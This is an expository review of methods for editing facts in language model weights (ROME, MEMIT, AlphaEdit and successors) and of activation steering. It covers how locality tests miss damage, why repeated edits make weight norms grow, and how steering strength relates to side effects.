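Researchers usually check for side effects with a locality test, which measures whether the model's answers to questions outside the edit have stayed the same. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reports two cases where this test gave the wrong result. After one edit, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275. After another, its locality score was zero, but its perplexity was 68.38, almost exactly the original value, and its common-sense score had hardly changed. A locality test uses short completions to a handful of questions, so it can easily miss that a model has lost the ability to write. Averaging over thousands of edits can also hide a few collapses.

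Whether a test detects side effects also depends on its questions. Meng and colleagues doubted the locality test in zsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset, because it draws questions at random from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to spill over to similar subjects. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* cites work by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who added text about an edited fact to unrelated prompts and found that the answers shifted towards the edit's target.

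In the audit of ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the yes-or-no questionnaire missed changes in a model that still wrote fluently, because two models can both answer "yes" and then justify it differently. Besides the drift in topic and ethics, Pope and colleagues found that the edited model tended to turn a conversation into an assessment, with rating scales and diagnostic labels, perhaps because the edits themselves used a structured question format. On unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, about 37 of 50 proposed differences passed the blind test. Given one answer from each model, the judging model matched them to the right models about 71% of the time. The shift was easy to detect statistically, but a user reading a single answer might not notice it.

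Tests of whether an edit succeeded can also miss failures. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to three models, again making each edit to a fresh copy. Average success was about 96% on the usual tests. When the team used the methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions and let the edited model answer freely, success averaged 38.5%.

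Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer before it predicts the next one. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that gets the first name wrong still receives "Horacio" and can earn credit for "Coppola". The usual tests also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hides any later errors.

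These flaws can also spoil a comparison of side effects between methods that seem equally successful. On Llama 3 8B, the corrected ROME scored 98.7% on the usual test, and GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the original weights, scored 99.9%. Under realistic conditions, ROME scored 69.1% and GRACE 1.8%. Matching the two on the usual score would therefore mean comparing the side effects of edits that often work with those of edits that almost never do.

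Yang and colleagues found consistently good locality after single edits, but they measured it with unrelated zsRE questions, a kind of test that Meng and colleagues had doubted. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found more damage in a model trained to reason at length before answering. Single ROME edits cut its score on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3.0%. Sometimes the edited model produced the right next token but then reasoned back to the old fact, or generated a plausible story to reconcile the old and new facts.

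### Edits that change too little

ROME's formula also shows why an edit may fail to spread to facts that ought to change with it. For any other key k′, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta k' = r\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

In the two-input example, the edit changes the output for a stored key of (0, 1) by 0.99, and for a key of (1, 0) by only 0.0099. The edit spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not their facts follow from the new one. A fact that does follow but has a very different key stays the same. Meng and colleagues found that an edit may not carry over even to the same sentence reversed. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they have different subjects.

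*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies, and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. Some of its questions test whether the new fact carries over to other names for the subject or combines with facts the model already knows. Others test whether the subject's remaining properties stay the same. Leading editing methods often failed to make the implied changes. As *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes, models did worst on two-step questions, such as which language people speak around the relocated Space Needle, and later work found that performance fell further with more steps.

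A locality test gives an edit a higher score when the model's other answers stay the same, so on its own it favours edits with no ripple effects. Separating wanted from unwanted ripples may be hard, because both seem to depend on similarity. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that Wang and colleagues proposed that irrelevant facts are more vulnerable to unwanted changes when their internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. It also reports that Qin and colleagues analysed wanted ripples through the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and related facts. If the two kinds of similarity overlap, a narrower edit will prevent some wanted changes along with the unwanted ones.

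Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids part of this conflict. On RippleEdits, a simple version beat the methods that change weights. In the tests on the reasoning model, a system that retrieves relevant new facts and adds them to the prompt answered 85% of edited questions correctly, compared with 36% for ROME. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, it scored 42%, compared with 18% for ROME, and it left the score on unrelated questions unchanged. However, each answer takes longer.

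### Minimal change in the theory of belief

Deciding which other facts should change is an old problem in philosophy and logic. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* argues that researchers have framed editing as belief revision without solid theoretical foundations, and lists twelve open problems. One is that some edits have many unknown consequences. If the Space Needle is in Paris, either someone moved it there or it never stood in Seattle. These possibilities imply different answers about Seattle's skyline in 1990, and the edit request does not specify which is true. Other problems concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

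The leading theory of belief revision is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything its members entail. When a new sentence is consistent with the set, the person adds it and everything that follows from it and the existing beliefs together.

Giving up a belief is harder. Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that Seattle is in Washington State can't stop believing that the Space Needle is in Washington without also giving up one of the first two beliefs. The essay *Belief Revision* describes AGM's answer as a principle of "informational economy", under which people give up no belief unnecessarily.

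This principle resembles the minimality assumption, but it applies to sets of beliefs that already include their consequences, so a minimal revision in AGM also revises what follows from the changed belief. A minimal change to a weight matrix carries over to those consequences only where their keys happen to be similar to the edited one. This undermines the fourth premise, that the smallest change that passes the test also serves the purpose, unless the test also covers the consequences.

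Even for beliefs, the principle is controversial. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott distinguishes two versions of it. One is that people should change their earlier beliefs as little as possible. The other is that, when they have a choice, they should give up their least entrenched beliefs. Rott argues that both are dogmas. Belief revision theorists widely proclaim them, but he denies that their theories rest on informational economy.

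A standard result in logic shows that the first version, taken literally, forces people to form opinions on unrelated questions. Suppose someone believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle and has no opinion on whether the number of boulders on Mars is odd or even. Since beliefs include their consequences, this person also believes "the Space Needle is in Seattle or the number is even" and "the Space Needle is in Seattle or the number is odd". Together, these imply that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so on learning that it is not, the person has to drop at least one of them. Keeping as many beliefs as possible means keeping the other, which now implies a definite answer about the boulders. AGM lets people avoid this by dropping more than the strict minimum. Its rules even permit someone whose beliefs contradict a new sentence to drop every earlier belief and keep only the new sentence and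 its consequences.

The second version has a rough counterpart in ROME. C most strongly protects the directions that occur most often in the keys, so frequency in effect serves as the measure of entrenchment. As a result, a common misconception can get more protection than an obscure truth.

Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, calls a change Pareto-minimal if no alternative is smaller in one respect without being larger in another. Schulte shows that this constrains revision less than the standard AGM rules do, since many changes can qualify as minimal. In the Washington example, giving up the belief about the Space Needle and giving up the belief about Seattle each discard something the other keeps, so neither is the smaller change. The person has to decide which belief to keep based on which has better evidence.

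## Many small edits to the same model

Facts keep changing, so anyone who corrects a model by editing its weights will probably have to do so repeatedly. Making edits one after another is much harder than making them all at once. MEMIT succeeded with nearly all of 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 19,086 edits to GPT-J one at a time, and by the end the model gave only 2.0% of the new answers.

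Each of those edits was minimal by MEMIT's own measure, but only relative to the model it was applied to. MEMIT's formula preserves the matrix's current outputs for the stored keys, including any damage from earlier edits, and doesn't pull the matrix back towards the original. So the first premise, that the starting system is acceptable, gets weaker as the edits accumulate.

### How small steps add up

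For a series of weight changes Δ₁, …, Δₙ, the squared norm of the total is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|\Delta_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle.$$

The last term is positive when the changes tend to point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they partly cancel. If every step has length δ and the average cosine between two steps is c, the total has length

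$$\delta\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)c)}.$$

Random directions among millions of weights are almost perpendicular, so c is close to zero and the total grows as √n. If all the steps point the same way, c is 1 and the total grows as n. After 10,000 steps of length 1, the total is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Even an average cosine of 0.01 gives a total of about 1,005, roughly ten times the total for random steps. The effect on behaviour differs even more, because while the total change is small, the KL divergence from the original model grows roughly as n for random steps and as n² for aligned ones.

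The total change from real edits can grow faster than either rule predicts. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) reports that MEMIT's total change to Mistral 7B had a norm of 168 after 500 edits and 681 after 1,500. Tripling the number of equal-sized steps would multiply the norm by 1.7 if their directions were random and by 3 if they were all the same. The norm rose by a factor of 4.1, so the later edits must have been larger than the earlier ones or more closely aligned.

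### Why the edited matrices keep growing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain how edits get longer. They take the simplest form of ROME's edit, which treats all key directions equally, and show that

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. In their measurements, new values were longer on average, and the gap widened as the matrix grew. Each edit therefore enlarges the matrix, which leads to a longer value at the next edit. This feedback makes its norm grow roughly exponentially, as they observed with MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J.

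Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, changing one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. Under MEMIT, these matrices grew to more than ten times their original norm. Under AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave stored keys unaffected, they roughly doubled. The norms rose after every update. Even random updates would produce a steady rise, because a random update is nearly perpendicular to the matrix and so increases its norm slightly. But a tenfold increase requires a total change whose norm is at least nine times that of the original matrix.

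A language model adds the outputs of all its layers together, so an oversized matrix, which makes its layer's outputs longer, gives that layer more influence over the result. Before editing, layer 8 supplied about 1% of the summed length of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT, where the five edited layers together supplied 85%. The team calls this "importance hacking". It helps an edit succeed because the new answer outweighs the other layers' contributions, but unrelated tasks may need those contributions.

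The layers after the edit also receive unfamiliar inputs. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers that could tell which layer of GPT-2 XL an activation came from with almost 100% accuracy. After 2,000 ROME edits, the classifiers often assigned activations to the wrong layer, and activations at layer 40 had shrunk to about half their original length. Later edits may do more harm than early ones. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracks a matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch an input. The higher this ratio, the more one edit can disturb stored associations, and it rose rapidly under every editing method tested.

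To test whether norm growth was to blame, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a penalty on the squared norm of the weight change to MEMIT. The update becomes

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}(C + K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their full method, ENCORE, also stops adjusting the target value once the new answer is the model's most likely one. Without this early stopping, MEMIT gave edited facts an average probability of 77% on Llama 3, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in training.

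| Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits | Edited facts | Reworded | Neighbours | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 466 |

*The first three scores are percentages of prompts on which the model favoured the intended answer over one alternative, so 50 is what guessing would give. Low fluency means repetitive text.*

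The penalty did the most to restore the edits, and it also kept general test scores up for longer. It did not improve fluency, which recovered only with early stopping. The penalty can change an edit's direction substantially, as well as its length. In the earlier two-input example, with C = diag(100, 1) and a key of (1, 1), ROME's edit puts about 100 times as much change on the second input as on the first. With λ = 100, the ratio falls to about two. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that length was the problem, and the same penalty helped AlphaEdit much less.

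### Keeping edits away from stored keys

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to preserve the model's outputs for stored keys however large the total change becomes. It multiplies each change Δ by a projection matrix P that removes all the directions in which the stored keys K lie, so that PK = 0. The resulting change ΔP leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, and so does the sum of any number of such changes.

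However, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *BetaEdit* that the stored keys normally make some use of every direction, which leaves no unused direction for an edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its singular value in C falls below a threshold such as 0.02. Suppose C = diag(100, 0.01). The projection keeps only the second input, and an edit of (0, 1) causes a disturbance of 0.01 instead of zero. A hundred such edits add up to (0, 100), which causes a disturbance of 0.01 × 100² = 100. On Llama 3 8B, Liu, Liu and Li found that the change in stored outputs kept growing over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and often exceeded the change under MEMIT.

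AlphaEdit still tends to last longer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 collapsed after about 400 edits with MEMIT and about 4,000 with AlphaEdit. But the advantage depends on the model. After 10,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit's success rate was 61% and MEMIT's was 81%, the reverse of their order on Llama 3. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* also tests sequential edits on the reasoning model it used for single edits. With AlphaEdit, the model answered 46% of edited questions correctly, and its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. With ROME, it answered 1% of edited questions correctly. The system that adds new facts to the prompt accumulates no weight changes, and it scored 90%.

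RECT, another method from 2024, keeps only the entries of each update that are largest relative to the weights they alter and sets the rest to zero. This did not help much over long sequences of edits. RECT collapsed at about the same point as MEMIT on Llama 3, and after the full run of zsRE edits its success rate was within 0.1 points of zero on all three models that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, RECT and doubling MEMIT's penalty on disturbing stored keys both reduced the total weight change somewhat but made edits less successful. A likely reason is that both make the updates smaller but do little to stop them from pointing in the same direction.

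Adding the keys of earlier edits to C worked better, because it steers each new edit away from directions that earlier ones used. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the total change smaller, provided that no two edits partly cancel. Adding these keys also preserved more of the model's general ability. When they added random keys instead, which increases the penalty without targeting past edits, the edits succeeded less often.

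### When earlier edits help later ones

Some recent editors remain usable after hundreds of thousands of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a step these editors share, which it calls lifelong normalisation. *UltraEdit* (2025), for example, combines this step with a formula for the smallest weight change that best fits the edits.

For each edit, these methods compute a gradient that shows how to change a layer's output to make the new answer more likely. They keep a running mean m and standard deviation σ for every entry of the gradient, and replace each entry z with (z − m)/σ before computing the weight change.

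Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common, which would add up fastest. Suppose each edit combines a shared component of length 0.1 with an individual component of length 1 in a random direction. After 10,000 edits, the individual components add up to a length of about 100 and the shared ones to 1,000. Removing the shared components would cut the total by about 90%.

The estimate of the mean improves as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues tested this by making the second half of a long sequence of edits both on its own and after the first half. The second half worked better when the first half came before it.

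The team also proves that each update stays bounded in size and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. The proof assumes, among other things, that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly. The sum of the updates can still grow with the square root of the number of edits. With StableEdit, the team's improved version, Llama 3 8B's success rate was 81% after about 17,000 edits and 72% after 500,000, so later edits probably still weaken earlier ones, though slowly. The edited model's scores on general language tests stayed close to the original's for at least 30,000 edits.

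One of the paper's experiments shows that StableEdit needs normalisation for its edits to work at all, but not that normalisation prevents damage. Without it, StableEdit's success on Mistral 7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which the paper describes as a collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the three other scores reported for both models matched to within 0.03 points, so the editor had apparently changed almost nothing.

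### The small-perturbation hypothesis

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic about what repeated edits can achieve. Its analysis uses a small-perturbation hypothesis, which assumes that a single edit is small enough for the change in a layer's activations to be roughly proportional to the change in its weights. It also assumes that the main directions in which activations vary do not change over a short run of edits.

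Under these assumptions, the effects of successive edits add. If T edits all push activations the same way along a direction in which activations normally vary little, the distortion relative to that normal variation is T times the distortion from one edit. This is again the aligned case, which is the worst case. If the edits pushed in random directions, the distortion would grow only as √T.

Measurements support the first assumption for single edits in many layers. The second stops holding as edits accumulate, because the directions with little variation rotate quickly. The paper argues that real damage is then likely to be worse than the linear formula predicts, but the formula can't be used to estimate how much worse. The paper calls its framework a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive theory.

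Its evidence linking distortion to failure is also mixed. The rank correlation between distortion and success on edited facts was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the strong correlations don't show that distortion causes failure, since both could rise independently with the number of edits.

### Does a large norm cause the damage?

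The same problem affects the link between norm and collapse, so the most useful experiments vary length and direction separately. Experiments with projection methods usually can't do this. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) proves that its projection never lengthens an update, so any benefit could come from the new direction or the shorter length.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescaled each new value vector to a length typical of edits to the original model and kept its direction. On Llama 3, this delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits, had still not collapsed when the test ended at 20,877. MEMIT's success on single edits was unchanged, so the rescaling did not simply weaken the edits. Growth in length therefore seems to cause part of the damage. However, an edit depends on the difference between the new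 and old values, and shortening the new value also slightly changes the direction of that difference, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of length.

Cai and Cao instead compared different directions at nearly the same norm. Their method, O-Edit+, removes the part of each edit that overlaps with earlier edits or with gradients computed on Wikipedia text. They also shrank MEMIT's total change to a similar norm in four other ways: training the target value for fewer steps, zeroing random entries, removing random directions, and scaling every update down.

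| Mistral 7B | Edits | Norm of total change | Edited facts correct (%) | Unrelated answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 500 | 168 | 50 | 10 |
| MEMIT, shrunk in four ways | 500 | 102–109 | 41–60 | 30–44 |
| O-Edit+ | 500 | 109 | 81 | 60 |
| MEMIT | 1,500 | 681 | 19 | 5 |
| MEMIT, shrunk in four ways | 1,500 | 355–367 | 18–22 | 4–9 |
| O-Edit+ | 1,500 | 361 | 61 | 53 |

After 500 edits, shrinking the change by any method protected unrelated answers, which fits a "yes" to the strength question. After 1,500, nearly halving the norm barely helped unless the directions were right. The table also has a clear counterexample on the ranking question, because O-Edit+ after 1,500 edits had changed the model more than twice as much as MEMIT after 500, yet it did better on both edited and unrelated facts. Cai and Cao conclude that a smaller total change is necessary but not sufficient.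 Their results support "not sufficient", but they did not test well-chosen directions with a large total, so "necessary" remains open.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found a similar dependence on direction when they added random changes, rather than edits, to Llama 3 8B. The changes had equal Frobenius norm, and each was confined to a different group of input directions. Changes to the directions that the weights amplify most caused sharp drops on language tests, while changes to those they amplify least had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the most amplified groups contain fewer directions and the change is therefore more concentrated. But when the team filtered out the parts of MEMIT's edits that touched the most amplified directions, MEMIT still had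 a success rate of 83% on zsRE after 10,000 edits.

An edit can also hold a matrix's norm exactly constant. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply the matrix by a rotation instead of adding an update, and report that edited models keep 95.7% of their general abilities. The constant norm can't fully explain this result, because reversing the sign of every weight would also preserve the norm but would reverse the sign of every output of the matrix. Their method also picks the rotation that best balances the new facts against the stored ones.

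Conversely, Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the norms of matrices throughout Llama 2 7B rose during three kinds of further training on programming, without evident harm. They suggest growth is harmless when all the matrices grow together. An alarm based on a single matrix's norm would have gone off during that training, but it would miss a harmful rotation.

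## Steering strength and side effects

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so its side effects can't accumulate across interventions as they do with edits, and anyone running the model can turn it down or off. A single number, the coefficient, controls the size of the change, which makes steering a convenient way to test whether smaller interventions are safer.

### Building and scaling a steering vector

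The usual recipe starts with pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest. To make a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, took 900 questions and gave each one a sycophantic answer and an independent one. Raj ran the model on both versions and recorded its activation at the answer in a given layer, h⁺ for the sycophantic version and h⁻ for the other. The steering vector is the average difference:

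$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

Features that the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, largely cancel out, but any other consistent difference between them remains in the vector. If sycophantic answers also tend to be warmer, the vector will partly encode warmth.

While the model writes its answer, steering replaces the activation x at each token with

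$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

A positive coefficient α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The coefficient alone is a poor measure of size, because vectors differ in length and so do activations. Raj therefore gives every vector in a layer the same length m and divides by r, the average length of an unsteered activation in that layer. The relative strength is

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m}{r}.$$

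If the steering vectors have length 5 and activations have an average length of 50, a coefficient of 2 produces a change one-fifth as long as a typical activation, which is a relative strength of 0.2.

Even this measure does not carry over from one model to another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, also scale their vectors to the typical activation length. For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text. The limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A relative strength of 0.1 would be too high for every vector in Gemma and well below the limit for every vector in Qwen.

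### What a limit on lost accuracy protects

Raj tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and willingness to accept shutdown. For each behaviour, in each direction, Raj looked for the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the loss of accuracy within a set limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The loss had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj calls the best effects available across the different limits a behaviour-capability frontier. Raj then froze the coefficient and tested it on new questions.

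Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points during selection and 12.4 on new questions, but accuracy was less dependable. When the limit on accuracy loss was one percentage point, no useful coefficient passed in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Of the 24 interventions that passed, only 9 succeeded on both behaviour and accuracy when Raj retested them. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 succeeded, and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56 did. Some of the failures under the one-point limit may be noise, since chance alone can shift scores on benchmarks of this size by much of a point.

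Steering that stayed within the three-point limit on the three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by an average of 6.63% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by an average of 10.24 points. The GSM8K result is less certain. The perplexity result uses more than 32,000 tokens per model, but Raj tested GSM8K on only 64 questions, so one changed answer shifts the score by 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop when considered individually. All 56 used the same questions, so averaging over them removes less uncertainty than it would with different questions for each condition. A drop is still plausible, because GSM8K requires the model to write out several correct steps, which gives a small disturbance at every token more chances to cause an error than a multiple-choice test does.

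The two-choice questions Raj used to measure behaviour could also mislead. When the steered models wrote freely, a judge model scored their answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with positive steering and 1.35 with negative. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so the vectors chosen to reduce it seem to have increased it slightly. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour, but this is the kind of failure the fourth premise rules out, where a change passes the test without serving its purpose.

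### One vector, many behaviours

Benchmarks of ability miss most of what a steering vector might change, such as tone, caution or the habit of asking questions. Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, from empathy to restraint in patching code, and built a vector for each. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, 52 in each of two Gemma models and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

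They then ran each vector at five strengths within its coherent range, on 96 prompts with four samples per prompt. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a four-point scale. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores of one against the strength of steering towards the other, then multiplied the slope by the width of the coherent range to get the total change. These changes form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

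Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically reliable side effect, an average of 22 to 33 per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unrequested suggestions. On the same model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

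Many of these changes may be harmless. A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to elaborate ones full of examples and suggestions, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Whether a longer answer is worse depends on the user, so a count of side effects is weak evidence about the third premise, that harm increases with the amount of change. The judge model's scores also need some caution. One author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, and agreement reached the team's threshold for only four behaviours.

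Steering in random directions at 7.5 times the usual coefficient moved the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median side effect, though this was a small check with a single random seed. Raj found that random vectors also had little of the intended effect. They raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 for real vectors of the same length. Even when Raj scaled the random vectors until they disturbed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did, measured by KL divergence, their effect on the target stayed close to zero. These results match the theory for weights, where a change in a random direction usually has little effect. Raj did not measure how much the random vectors lowered accuracy, so we can't tell from these results whether a real vector lowers it more than a random vector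 of the same length.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Direction may not be a much better guide to side effects than length. Researchers often compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, expecting vectors that point in similar directions to affect each other's behaviours. In tests by Ong and colleagues, this cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

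The cosine between two steering vectors can't fully predict their side effects, partly because it is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign.

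Ong and colleagues therefore use different vectors for causing a behaviour and for detecting it. Their forecast has two parts, both of which they fit to ordinary text from the unsteered model. For each behaviour j, they train a probe r_j, a direction in a later layer along which the activations best predict the judge's score. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation in the later layer from the activation in the layer where steering acts. Adding the vector v_i should then shift the later activation by Wv_i, and the predicted side effect on behaviour j is

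$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j^{\top} W v_i.$$

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations that pass unchanged from one layer to the next, so W is the identity. Behaviour A has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and behaviour B has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). The formula predicts that steering towards A raises B by 0.5 and steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. A cosine check would predict neither effect, because the two vectors are perpendicular and their cosine is zero.

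Among the tenth of side effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50–58% of the time. Plain cosine got 66–75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The method was better than cosine at ranking behaviours by how far they would rise or fall, with an average rank correlation with the measured changes of 0.27–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine. It also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working vector.

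The forecast is worse at identifying the largest side effects. How far a behaviour shifts depends mostly on the behaviour itself, because some behaviours shift under almost any steering. A list of those behaviours identified the largest side effects more often than the forecast did, although compiling the list requires steering experiments and the forecast does not.

### Turning one vector down

For a single vector, halving the strength roughly halves each side effect. Ong and colleagues fitted straight lines that describe their data fairly well, with small but real curvature. KL divergence falls faster. The formula for small weight changes also applies to small activation changes, and it predicts that KL grows with the square of the strength. In the context-grounding experiment described earlier, quadrupling the multiplier increased the KL almost exactly sixteenfold. Linear side effects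 are compatible with quadratic KL because Pinsker's inequality allows probabilities to change in proportion to the square root of the KL.

This makes weaker steering safer but not more efficient. If the intended effect also shrinks in proportion to strength, turning the vector down reduces the benefit by the same proportion as the side effects. Someone who needs a certain amount of the behaviour with fewer side effects has to find a better vector.

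In Raj's data, stronger steering was strongly associated with more damage. Across the 56 conditions, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the increase in language-modelling loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and 0.572 with lost accuracy on GSM8K. Each condition used a different vector or direction, at the coefficient selected from the frontier, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of turning one vector down. They also don't rank ways of reaching the same goal, because the vectors had different goals and succeeded to different degrees.

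Yang and colleagues ran most of their adjustable methods at 14 strengths each. Side effects, averaged over eleven measures of ability, safety and text quality, generally grew with strength. The off-target gains from weak steering, mentioned earlier, are the exception. On the smaller of the two models, several vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the steered concept overlapped with something the test required, because the reversed vectors should also have helped if weak disturbances helped in general.

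A simple model would produce this pattern. Suppose steering changes accuracy by 2α − α² points, where the first term comes from the overlap and the second from general disruption. Accuracy rises by one point at α = 1, returns to its starting level at α = 2 and falls by three points at α = 3. It also falls by three points at α = −1, where the vector is reversed. Reducing α from 3 to 1 helps, but reducing it further to 0 loses the one-point gain. The unsteered model is therefore not the most accurate, which is a small failure of the first premise.

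### Comparing vectors of different lengths

Length is a less reliable guide for ranking different vectors, because some disturb other behaviours more per unit of length. On Gemma-3-12B, Ong and colleagues could push some vectors only to a relative strength of 0.02 before the text degraded. These vectors changed other behaviours by a median of 5.03 points per unit of strength, compared with 2.24 for vectors that stayed coherent up to 0.06. Multiplying each rate by its limit gives an average shift of about 0.10 points for the first group and 0.13 for the second. At those limits, the second group's vectors were three times as long but had only about a third more side effects. The vectors target different behaviours, so this isn't a full ranking test, but it shows that a longer vector could easily have fewer side effects in such a test.

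Side effects also depend on where the vector enters the model. Raj applied vectors at a fixed relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths and measured how far each one moved the other six behaviours. The average shift was 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the layers where steering worked best also lay near the middle, so an engineer might need a shorter vector there.

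### COAST and weighted distance

If some directions are more sensitive than others, a better measure of size should give them more weight. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat each concept that a model represents as a direction f. Moving an activation from h to x changes its component along f by fᵀ(x − h). The average of the square of this change over all the concepts other than the target is

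$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\!\left[f f^{\top}\right].$$

They call this quantity collateral damage. Nobody can list every concept in a model, so they compute Σ by averaging hhᵀ over the activations of 100,000 tokens. Σ plays the same role for activations as the key covariance C does for weights in ROME, and it has the same weakness with directions that are rare in the reference text.

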